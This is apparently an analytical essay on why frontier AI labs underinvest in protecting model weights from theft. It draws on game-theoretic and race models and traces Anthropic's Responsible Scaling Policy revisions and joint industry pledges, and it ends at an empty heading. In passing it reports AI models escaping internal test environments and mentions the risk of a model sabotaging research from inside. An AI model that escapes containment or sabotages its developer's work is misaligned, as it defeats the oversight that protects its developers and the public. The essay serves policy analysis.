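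The simplest version has two identical airlines. An airline that doesn't screen bags has a probability p of loading a bomb from its own check-in, and a rival that doesn't screen passes it a bomb with probability q. Either event causes a loss L, and screening costs c. An important assumption is that a second bomb adds no further loss, because a plane can only be destroyed once. Screening therefore saves an airline pL if the other airline also screens, but only pL(1 − q) if it doesn't. The savings are smaller by pqL because the rival's bomb might destroy the plane anyway.

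Kunreuther and Heal work through an example with p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000. Their formulas give four possible situations, depending on the cost of screening.

| Cost of screening | What each airline does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Screens, whatever the other does | Nothing |
| 180 to 200 | Screens only if it expects the other to | Assurance |
| 200 to 280 | Doesn't screen, though both would gain if both did | Sanctions |
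| Above 280 | Doesn't screen, and the two wouldn't gain jointly | Pressure on behalf of outsiders |

The two games are therefore the same problem with different security costs. Airlines are in something like the shared-harm game when screening costs 185, and in the head-start game when it costs 220.

The comparison with labs isn't exact, but a rival's weak security can hurt a lab in two ways. First, an intruder can get from one company to another through a contractor or cloud provider they share. Second, a thief who has stolen one lab's model has less need for another's, and the damage from a powerful model in the wrong hands has already happened. This is close to the assumption about the plane. A lab that expects its rivals to lose comparable models therefore gains less by protecting its own.

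A lab also has less reason to protect its models when more of the other labs are unprotected. Kunreuther and Heal note that a computer virus, unlike a bomb on a plane, can damage every machine on a network. A stolen model is more like the virus, since a single copy can do harm in many places. In their network version, with the same illustrative numbers, a company will pay up to 180 for protection if it has one unprotected neighbor, about 131 if it has four, and about 77 if it has nine. The amount approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbors grows. This model probably overstates the problem for frontier labs, because their AI models are not identical. A spy who wants the best model gains less by stealing the fourth best, so the leading lab keeps more of its incentive to invest in security.

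If thieves can see which labs are well protected, however, they'll try the others first, which gives each lab a reason to invest more so that it is a little harder to rob than its neighbor. Kunreuther and Heal contrast their problem with research on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so each device protects other owners too, and drivers buy too few. Visible security can shift the theft to someone else, so companies may buy more of it than they jointly need. But an intelligence agency that wants one particular lab's model won't settle for another, so this effect is probably weakest against the attackers that costly security is meant to stop.

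The burden a measure places on a lab seems the best guide to which game applies. Labs will adopt the least burdensome measures on their own. For measures in the middle, which might include much of SL3, assurance could be enough. SL4 and SL5 take up research time and hamper hiring and sales, so they look more like the head-start game. Brundage writes that a company that dramatically raised its security alone would slow down both its research and its products. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Nobody has measured the payoffs, so this remains a judgment. It would be wrong if lab leaders came to believe that a single theft would badly damage the whole industry, for example by provoking a government takeover.

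Even where assurance about rivals' security would be enough to get labs to invest in their own, they have little of it because they keep their security levels private. A lab that proved its security by showing a rival exactly how its defenses work would also help that rival, and anyone spying on it, get past them. An outside assessor who reported only whether a lab meets a standard would reveal less.

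Labs could also jointly fund research into cheaper security, as Brundage suggests. Some measures that now require sanctions might then require only assurance that other labs will adopt them too. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, cutting the cost from 220 to 190 is enough to remove the need for sanctions.

Liability, by contrast, would raise the amount a company is willing to pay for security. An airline that had to compensate its rival for a bomb transferred to the rival's plane would screen bags whenever screening cost less than (p + q)L, which is 300 in the example. That includes every cost at which sanctions are necessary. Kunreuther and Heal warn that proving the cause can be slow and expensive. Investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bag. Tracing a theft of model weights could be even harder, because copying the weights leaves the original file in place.

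But neither assurance nor a sanction run by the labs would necessarily protect the public, because even labs that cooperated perfectly would choose the security that was best for the labs. Suppose that $4 billion of the $50 billion loss in the earlier example falls on other labs. A lab that counted this as well as its own $2 billion loss would spend about $296 million and accept a 6% chance of theft. This is nearly twice what it would spend alone, but less than a third of the $950 million that would be best for everyone. The gap remains because the labs would still have no reason to count outsiders' losses. Kunreuther and Heal similarly argue that a building code can be justified even if building owners have no dispute with one another, because owners may ignore the wider economic disruption when a building collapses.

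### What do models of AI races add?

Most formal models of competition between AI developers cover how fast developers go or how much effort they put into making their systems safe, not how well they protect those systems against theft. The models are still useful here because costly security also takes time, and they show how much a company might sacrifice to avoid losing time.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of this work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so safety only counts against a team in the race. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if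 another team wins safely, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other winning.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With μ = 1 and the greatest enmity (e = 1), the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams are half as hostile (e = 0.5), they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

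If the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, or each other's, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows a competitor is close behind has more reason to cut corners. This is compatible with the shared-harm game, in which labs need to know more about each other, because the effect depends on what they learn. Knowing that a rival's security is strong can reassure a lab, while knowing that the rival's next model is nearly ready may frighten it into moving faster. An audit meant to provide assurance should therefore reveal as little as possible about capabilities.

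The race model leaves out any private benefit from precautions other than avoiding a disaster. Security also protects the value of winning, since a lab gains less from winning the race if its AI model is then stolen. For this reason alone, race models probably overstate how far labs would neglect security.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a quantitative model of three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety, chooses a constant share for research that makes models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

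In the baseline, racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the research share best for the labs jointly, they put in 0.06% and finish in 69 months, and the probability falls to 6%.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research. Gan then calculates how strongly the prize must reward early arrival for the labs to race that fast. The new result is how far this race departs from what the labs would choose together.

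Most of the gap between racing labs and labs under the common rule comes from fear of losing the prize. Gan measures danger as the sum of the monthly hazards of catastrophe over the whole period. Under the common rule, labs accept another month of delay if it lowers this total by at least 0.0025. A racing lab accepts the delay only if the total falls by at least 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that 0.083, ordinary impatience accounts for 0.0025, counting only a third of the hazard the lab creates adds 0.005, and the contest for the prize adds 0.075. Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest closes only 39%, because the contest and the uncounted hazard amplify each other. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44%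 if the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

One lab's restraint does little by itself. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from binding all three labs to the rule. Less drastic restraint achieves a similar fraction. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that sets no limit on speed.

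These results apply only partly to security. With Gan's numbers, if a lab lost six months to security while two equal rivals lost no time, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 24%. That would cost it roughly 14% of its expected earnings, before counting any benefit from the security. A lab might accept this, but only if it thought a theft was likely and would be very damaging. If all three labs lost the same six months, none would fall behind the others.

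Gan's model could even imply that stronger security against theft would intensify the race. Secrecy helps keep the race going by preserving a leader's advantage, and strong security would make that advantage last longer. If every lab instead published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal and that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Theft by a single rival would not slow the race the way publication to everyone would.

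The model also assumes that labs can't change their research share during the race, and it leaves the customer revenue they earn in that time out of what they maximize. If the period at full speed were shorter than about 13 months, no reward for early arrival would make labs choose the research share the model assumes. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight. The more durable conclusion is that a lab willing to slow down alongside its rivals may refuse to slow down alone.

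Competition does not always work against safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The businesses bear the cost when the model gives bad advice or offends a customer. Both the supplier and the businesses can invest in making such accidents rarer, mainly by collecting more training data. The supplier invests first. Each business then negotiates an access fee with the supplier, makes its own investment and decides how much to produce.

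Competition generally leads travel agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its competitors. The agency gains from this, but the industry has no more customers than before. The labs Gan describes also compete for business, but they win it by moving faster. The effect of competition on safety therefore depends on whether safety helps win customers.

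Even in this model, more competition can reduce total investment in safety, because it also lowers the businesses' profits and therefore what they gain by investing. Tsoy assumes that the AI model doesn't let one business drive out the rest, and deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The results concern frequent, fairly small errors that more training data can reduce.

A frontier lab is more like the supplier in this model than the travel agencies, and the supplier may invest too little. Its investment in safety benefits every business that uses its model, but the fees it can negotiate recover only part of that benefit. The businesses might pay for more safety if they could act together, but they don't when each bargains over its fee separately. The problem should be worse for theft. A travel agency notices when its chatbot insults a customer, but if a foreign state copies the model's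 weights, the chatbot works exactly as before, so the agency has little reason to pay more for a model that is harder to steal.

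## Do labs keep their own security promises when the cost rises?

A lab that expects competition to tempt it to weaken security later can promise strong security now, while the promise is easy to make. Safety frameworks work partly in this way. The best-documented one is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023 and had gone through nine versions by July 2026. Anthropic keeps the old versions online with a log of changes, so anyone can check what happened to each promise as the company's models reached the capabilities it was written for. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, still lists version 3.4, from July, as the newest (Anthropic 2026).

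### If-then commitments

The 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards. Each set, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), includes a deployment standard, which limits what users can do with the model, and a security standard, which protects the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) recalls in its announcement of version 3.0 that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

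Anthropic hoped that making safeguards a condition of training and launching models would push its staff to build the safeguards faster, and that other labs would adopt similar policies. It also recognized that one company might not manage some later safeguards alone, and hoped governments would see the danger and help by the time it needed them. Its most expensive promises therefore depended from the start on help it didn't control.

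Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 security before the company was ready. Anthropic could first use a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

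Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a strong private promise on paper, but the company decided whether it was keeping it. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, determined whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, and had already begun to. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, replaced the detailed list of ASL-3 controls with a description of what the controls had to achieve. It also removed protection against distillation from the ASL-2 security standard, because Anthropic judged that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need it.

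Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in March 2025, dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time Anthropic had models at the level below. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into levels. When it activated ASL-3 two months later, it still hadn't specified what ASL-4 security would involve.

### The insider exception

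Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month. The only substantive change in that version was which attackers the security standard had to stop.

ASL-3 security was meant to protect the weights against criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with similar resources. Version 2.1 also covered insiders, explicitly excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider.

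Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, whatever their skill, who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered "basic" insider risk, from employees with neither kind of access. ASL-3 security therefore no longer had to withstand the employees best placed to copy the weights. RAND's scale is stricter here, since protection against insiders begins at SL3.

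Anthropic saw bigger risks than theft at each capability threshold that called for ASL-3 security. At the weapons threshold, the worry is that large numbers of people will get a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a prompting trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. At the AI research threshold, the main danger was a model sabotaging the company's work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

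The argument about weapons is only partly convincing. A lab can patch a jailbreak, but it can't recall weights that an employee has posted online. If few employees have access, such a leak is less likely but no less harmful.

Anthropic still had defenses against the insiders it excluded from the standard. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes its October 2024 plans for ASL-3 security. Access to the weights would be temporary and require authorization from more than one person, and fake weights would serve as traps for thieves. A plausible reading is that Anthropic had many controls on insiders but couldn't show that they were strong enough, and changed the standard rather than delay. Nobody outside the company knows how long a delay would have been.

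### What ASL-3 shows about moderate costs

Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It has not published a budget, but in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy it expected the security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related areas. At a company of 2,000 people, that would be 100 to 200.

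Some of the planned controls also affect daily work. Researchers get tools that don't give them direct access to weights, only approved programs can run on staff computers, and the security team reviews changes to infrastructure. These measures go beyond basic security hygiene but are far less disruptive than the isolated networks and shielded buildings of the SL5 Standard.

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is probably the best evidence that a private policy can get a lab to spend moderately on security. As its policy required, Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also says the policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards.

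The evidence that the policy had an effect is stronger for safeguards against misuse than for weight security. Anthropic's main example is a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. A lab has less commercial reason to build classifiers than to protect its weights from criminals and competitors, so Anthropic might have adopted much of the same weight security without the policy, though perhaps later.

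### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these industry recommendations unilaterally. Version 3.4 (2026) keeps this division. The wording of the thresholds has changed between versions, so the rows below match only approximately.

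| What AI can do | Security in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.4 | Recommendation to the industry in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 required | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams develop new weapons | ASL-4 expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
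| Dramatically accelerate AI research | At least ASL-4, against theft by states | Security research, central records of AI development, and published risk reports | Roughly RAND's SL4, plus protection against the most privileged insiders |

Anthropic still promises ASL-3 security whatever other developers do. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy also required protection against theft by states once AI could dramatically accelerate research, but this is now only a recommendation for all developers. Anthropic still thinks a developer at the third threshold should be able to argue that even the most capable states couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing its weights.

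Anthropic has replaced the old requirement with a promise to try to improve. It will fund "moonshot" projects that look for unusual ways to achieve unprecedented security, and use AI to search its development records for threats. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets target dates for what Anthropic describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". The company says it will grade its own progress and try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes Anthropic's statement that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

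Anthropic does meet some of these goals. By April 2026 it had launched the moonshot projects and set more detailed goals for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. But launching a security project doesn't by itself make a lab's weights harder to steal, and the jailbreak system protects against misuse rather than theft.

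The new policy also relies more on disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report in which it must explain whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether its safeguards match its own recommendations to the industry. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. The reports give outsiders more information about a security gap, but the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to close it by any date.

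### What happened to the promise to pause?

Version 3.0 dropped the general rule that Anthropic would stop training when its security was inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the change as the end of a pledge to pause. The remaining provisions are in Appendix A, where Anthropic says how it will respond to competitors. Two of the appendix's three scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold.

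| Scenario | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed |
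| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic has promised to be careful when it is well ahead, or when everyone else is careful too. The appendix doesn't cover a close race in which at least one rival has weak security. A promise would matter most in that case, because the labs are then in the head-start game.

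The second scenario is a promise to cooperate if others do, which could work well in the shared-harm game. But it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and labs keep their security levels private. Suppose Anthropic has three competitors and is 80% sure that each is secure. If those judgments are independent, it can be only 51% sure that all three are. To be 90% sure of all three, it would have to be about 97% sure of each. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies.

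The third scenario also does little to promote costly security. It covers only safeguards that would cost Anthropic no more than they cost the competitor, and even then Anthropic does not have to delay anything.

In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added to version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4, Anthropic goes slightly further, saying it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic thus expresses willingness to pause but doesn't specify what would trigger a pause.

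### Were Anthropic's reasons good ones?

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements.

The thresholds seem to have been hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Research ability was also hard to measure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but it said that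 ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

Ambiguity is a good reason to change how a lab decides that it has reached a threshold, but a weaker reason to change what the lab must do afterwards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already required it to treat the threshold as crossed in unclear cases, and that rule worked for ASL-3. Ambiguity did make it harder for Anthropic to persuade other labs and governments to act, because it couldn't point to clear evidence of danger.

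Anthropic said that governments had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had not yet gained much support at the US federal level. It also listed some successes, including laws in California, New York and the European Union that require labs to publish safety frameworks. But the 2023 design had counted on governments to help with the safeguards that were hardest for one company to provide alone, and by 2026 Anthropic no longer expected that help to arrive on its own.

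The claim that one company can't meet the requirements deserves the most scrutiny. Anthropic supported it by quoting RAND's judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible", but it now recommends roughly SL4 to the industry, one level lower. In version 2.2, Anthropic required "at minimum" ASL-4 security and described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it wrote that the stronger safeguards might prove impossible without collective action. Anthropic had warned in version 2.2 that it might need something stronger than ASL-4, and stopping a top-priority state operation would take SL5, but RAND's judgment doesn't show that SL4 was out of reach.

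Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. It could presumably afford facilities costing the "tens of billions" that Nevo estimated, although it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. For a company in that position, the slower research that comes with strong security could be a bigger loss than the money spent on the buildings.

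Anthropic makes a similar argument in the policy. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, it may lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This could well be true, but any lab could use the same argument against almost any costly safeguard, so a lab's use of it is weak evidence that a particular safeguard was too expensive.

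### Competitor clauses at other labs

Before Anthropic made its safeguards depend on what its rivals did, several other labs had written similar conditions into the frameworks they published in 2025.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI said it would first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions at least require OpenAI to explain itself in public, but a safeguard only slightly stronger than a careless rival's might still be weak.

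The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework link capability thresholds to levels on RAND's scale and recommend higher levels for models that could automate AI research. DeepMind recommended these levels for the whole field and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite moved it closer to this approach.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 made an explicit exception for cost. It promised to protect Meta's most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". It also set its top threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a similar model, Meta could argue that its own didn't meet that description.

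xAI and Microsoft described their security mainly by the attackers it should stop. In August 2025, xAI's Risk Management Framework set the standard at a "motivated non-state actor", which leaves out foreign intelligence agencies. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 covered most cybercrime groups and insiders for high-risk models. Microsoft acknowledged that protecting the most dangerous models against advanced attackers needed more work, and said it would pause development if it found a risk it couldn't adequately reduce.

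In these versions, none of the five labs appears to have promised unconditionally to reach a specified level of security against a determined state. Anthropic's version 2.2 came closest, but Anthropic had not yet specified what ASL-4 would require.

### Broken promises or honest goals?

Critics accuse Anthropic of dropping its promises when they began to matter. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on its conduct. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that many employees joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, so that those companies will copy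 it.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defends the company's rewrite of the policy. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In Karnofsky's view, people had wrongly come to see the policy as binding on the company.

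The text of version 2.2 supports Karnofsky on this point. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. But the same document begins by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and a reader could reasonably have taken that at face value. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it said the situation of a careful developer falling behind less careful ones "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

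Karnofsky also argues that goals a lab will pursue do more good than promises it would break under pressure. GovAI researchers partly agree. The argument depends on how likely a lab is to keep the stronger promise. Suppose that SL4 would reduce the harm from theft five times as much as a modest improvement on ASL-3, and that the lab is 95% likely to deliver the modest improvement. Promising SL4 would then do more good if the lab had more than a 19% chance of keeping that promise. Even a broken promise could do some good if the lab began expensive preparations before giving up.

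A promise that is expensive to keep may also distort a lab's judgment. If crossing a threshold means halting research until the lab can resist a foreign intelligence service, the people who decide whether the lab has crossed it have a strong reason to say no. This concern is serious because the thresholds are ambiguous and company executives make the decision. A less demanding promise could make them more honest about what their models can do.

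A decision Anthropic made in November 2026 is a partial test. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors it had met its AI research threshold, which requires capabilities to improve at twice the normal pace, with automated research as a plausible cause. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The closest equivalent threshold in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-4 security, but under version 3.4, reaching the threshold mainly commits Anthropic to the security research, record-keeping, testing and reporting in its own plan.

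This gives some support to both sides. Anthropic weakened the security requirement in February and declared the threshold met in November, so the change removed an obligation that might soon have been very expensive. But Anthropic made that declaration even though its forecasts gave it ample grounds to wait, and after it had tightened the definition in July to rule out counting AI's contribution if overall progress was not speeding up. The defenders would predict this of a lab that had less to lose by admitting it had reached a threshold.

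There are other explanations for the declaration. Anthropic made it in a filing to financial regulators, where misleading investors can have legal consequences, and Zinner found no separate announcement. A denial would also have been harder to defend because METR, an outside evaluator, had reviewed an unredacted risk report. METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a speedup of 1.97 times, just short of double. It thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against this view.

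The ASL-3 decision also counts against a strong version of the argument that costly triggers distort a lab's judgment. Anthropic activated those safeguards when it was unsure whether they were necessary, even though they required money and staff time. Such triggers may distort judgment only when the required security is very expensive, but that is the kind of security version 3.0 stopped promising.

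### The November 2026 release pause

Three weeks after the filing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its policy doesn't appear to have required this. The pause also went further than Mowshowitz had expected in October, when he concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did.

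It is the clearest case so far of Anthropic voluntarily giving up release dates partly for security. It is unclear how much can be inferred from it about protecting weights, because the stated purpose combines safety and security. Private pressure also may not have been the main cause, since Anthropic acted after the escapes from internal testing earlier in the year and while Amodei was proposing legislation to control the pace of AI development.

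A pause in general release also doesn't stop a lab from training models or using them for its own research. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely. Rivals can catch up on sales during a release pause, but Anthropic can keep much of its research lead if its staff keep using the unreleased models. Those models would also be attractive targets for theft by states, and version 3.4 still doesn't commit Anthropic to protecting them at SL4.

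## Have joint pledges changed labs' security?

Anthropic says it can't follow its own security recommendations alone, because less careful rivals would get ahead. A joint pledge could address this problem, since every lab makes the same promise at once. But breaking the promise hurts a lab only if others can tell what it promised, find out what it did, and penalize it for falling short.

AI companies have signed four main pledges since 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that have signed all of them.

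| Pledge | Companies | Main promises on security | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Protect unreleased weights, guard against insiders, reward outsiders who report flaws | Immediate | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework that covers security for unreleased weights | February 2025 | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Stop models from hacking other systems, have outsiders assess the controls | None | None |
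| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10, with six countries | Develop a common way to evaluate models, share alerts about serious incidents | None | None reported |

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Of the joint pledges, the White House commitments deal most directly with model weights. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, lists the eight commitments. The third commits companies to protecting proprietary and unreleased weights with cybersecurity measures, safeguards against insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The fourth commits them to offering rewards to outsiders who find and report flaws.

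The document is only three pages long, and the White House did not define what would count as keeping any of the commitments. A company could claim to have kept its promise to protect model weights whether its defenses were designed to stop only opportunistic hackers (SL2) or state agencies as well (SL4).

The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model released by July 2023. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither wording clearly required a company to protect its existing models better. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did.

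The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them, including through security controls for unreleased weights. In 2025 METR counted 20 companies that had signed and 12 with a published framework, so at least eight had signed without publishing one, and the pledge contains no penalty for that.

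Companies that published a framework remained free to set their own thresholds and safeguards and to change them later. Meta limited its promise to what was commercially practicable, and Anthropic later turned its strongest security requirement into a recommendation to the industry. The Seoul commitments led more labs to write down their plans but did not require any particular level of security.

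### The Accord's four layers

President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

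Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
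3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from these teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

None of the four layers mentions model weights or theft. The first layer mentions cybersecurity, but only as an area in which a company monitors its models, alongside chemical threats. The promise about hacking is about containing models, which is understandable because three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside their test environments. A lab could keep all these promises and still store its weights where a foreign intelligence agency could copy them. An auditor might decide that controlling a model includes protecting its weights, but a lab could object that the text doesn't say so.

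webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report that goes through nearly the whole text, gives no deadline for any layer. Gan confirms that the Accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

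A pledge of costly security would have to name something that labs give up, such as research time, computing power or sales, and the Accord does not. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that the Accord sets aside no computing power for safety research and leaves open whether customers or research on more capable models should get less. In Gan's model, the Accord does not slow the race either, because each lab still chooses its own speed.

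The outside audit is still an improvement on the 2023 commitments. An auditor could assure each lab that its rivals are protecting their weights, which matters in the shared-harm game, but only by examining how they do it. The Accord doesn't require that examination, though the companies could add it later, since they have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Nvidia's signature could also help, because labs need chip features that only manufacturers can supply, but the Accord doesn't require Nvidia to supply any.

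### The Paris Call

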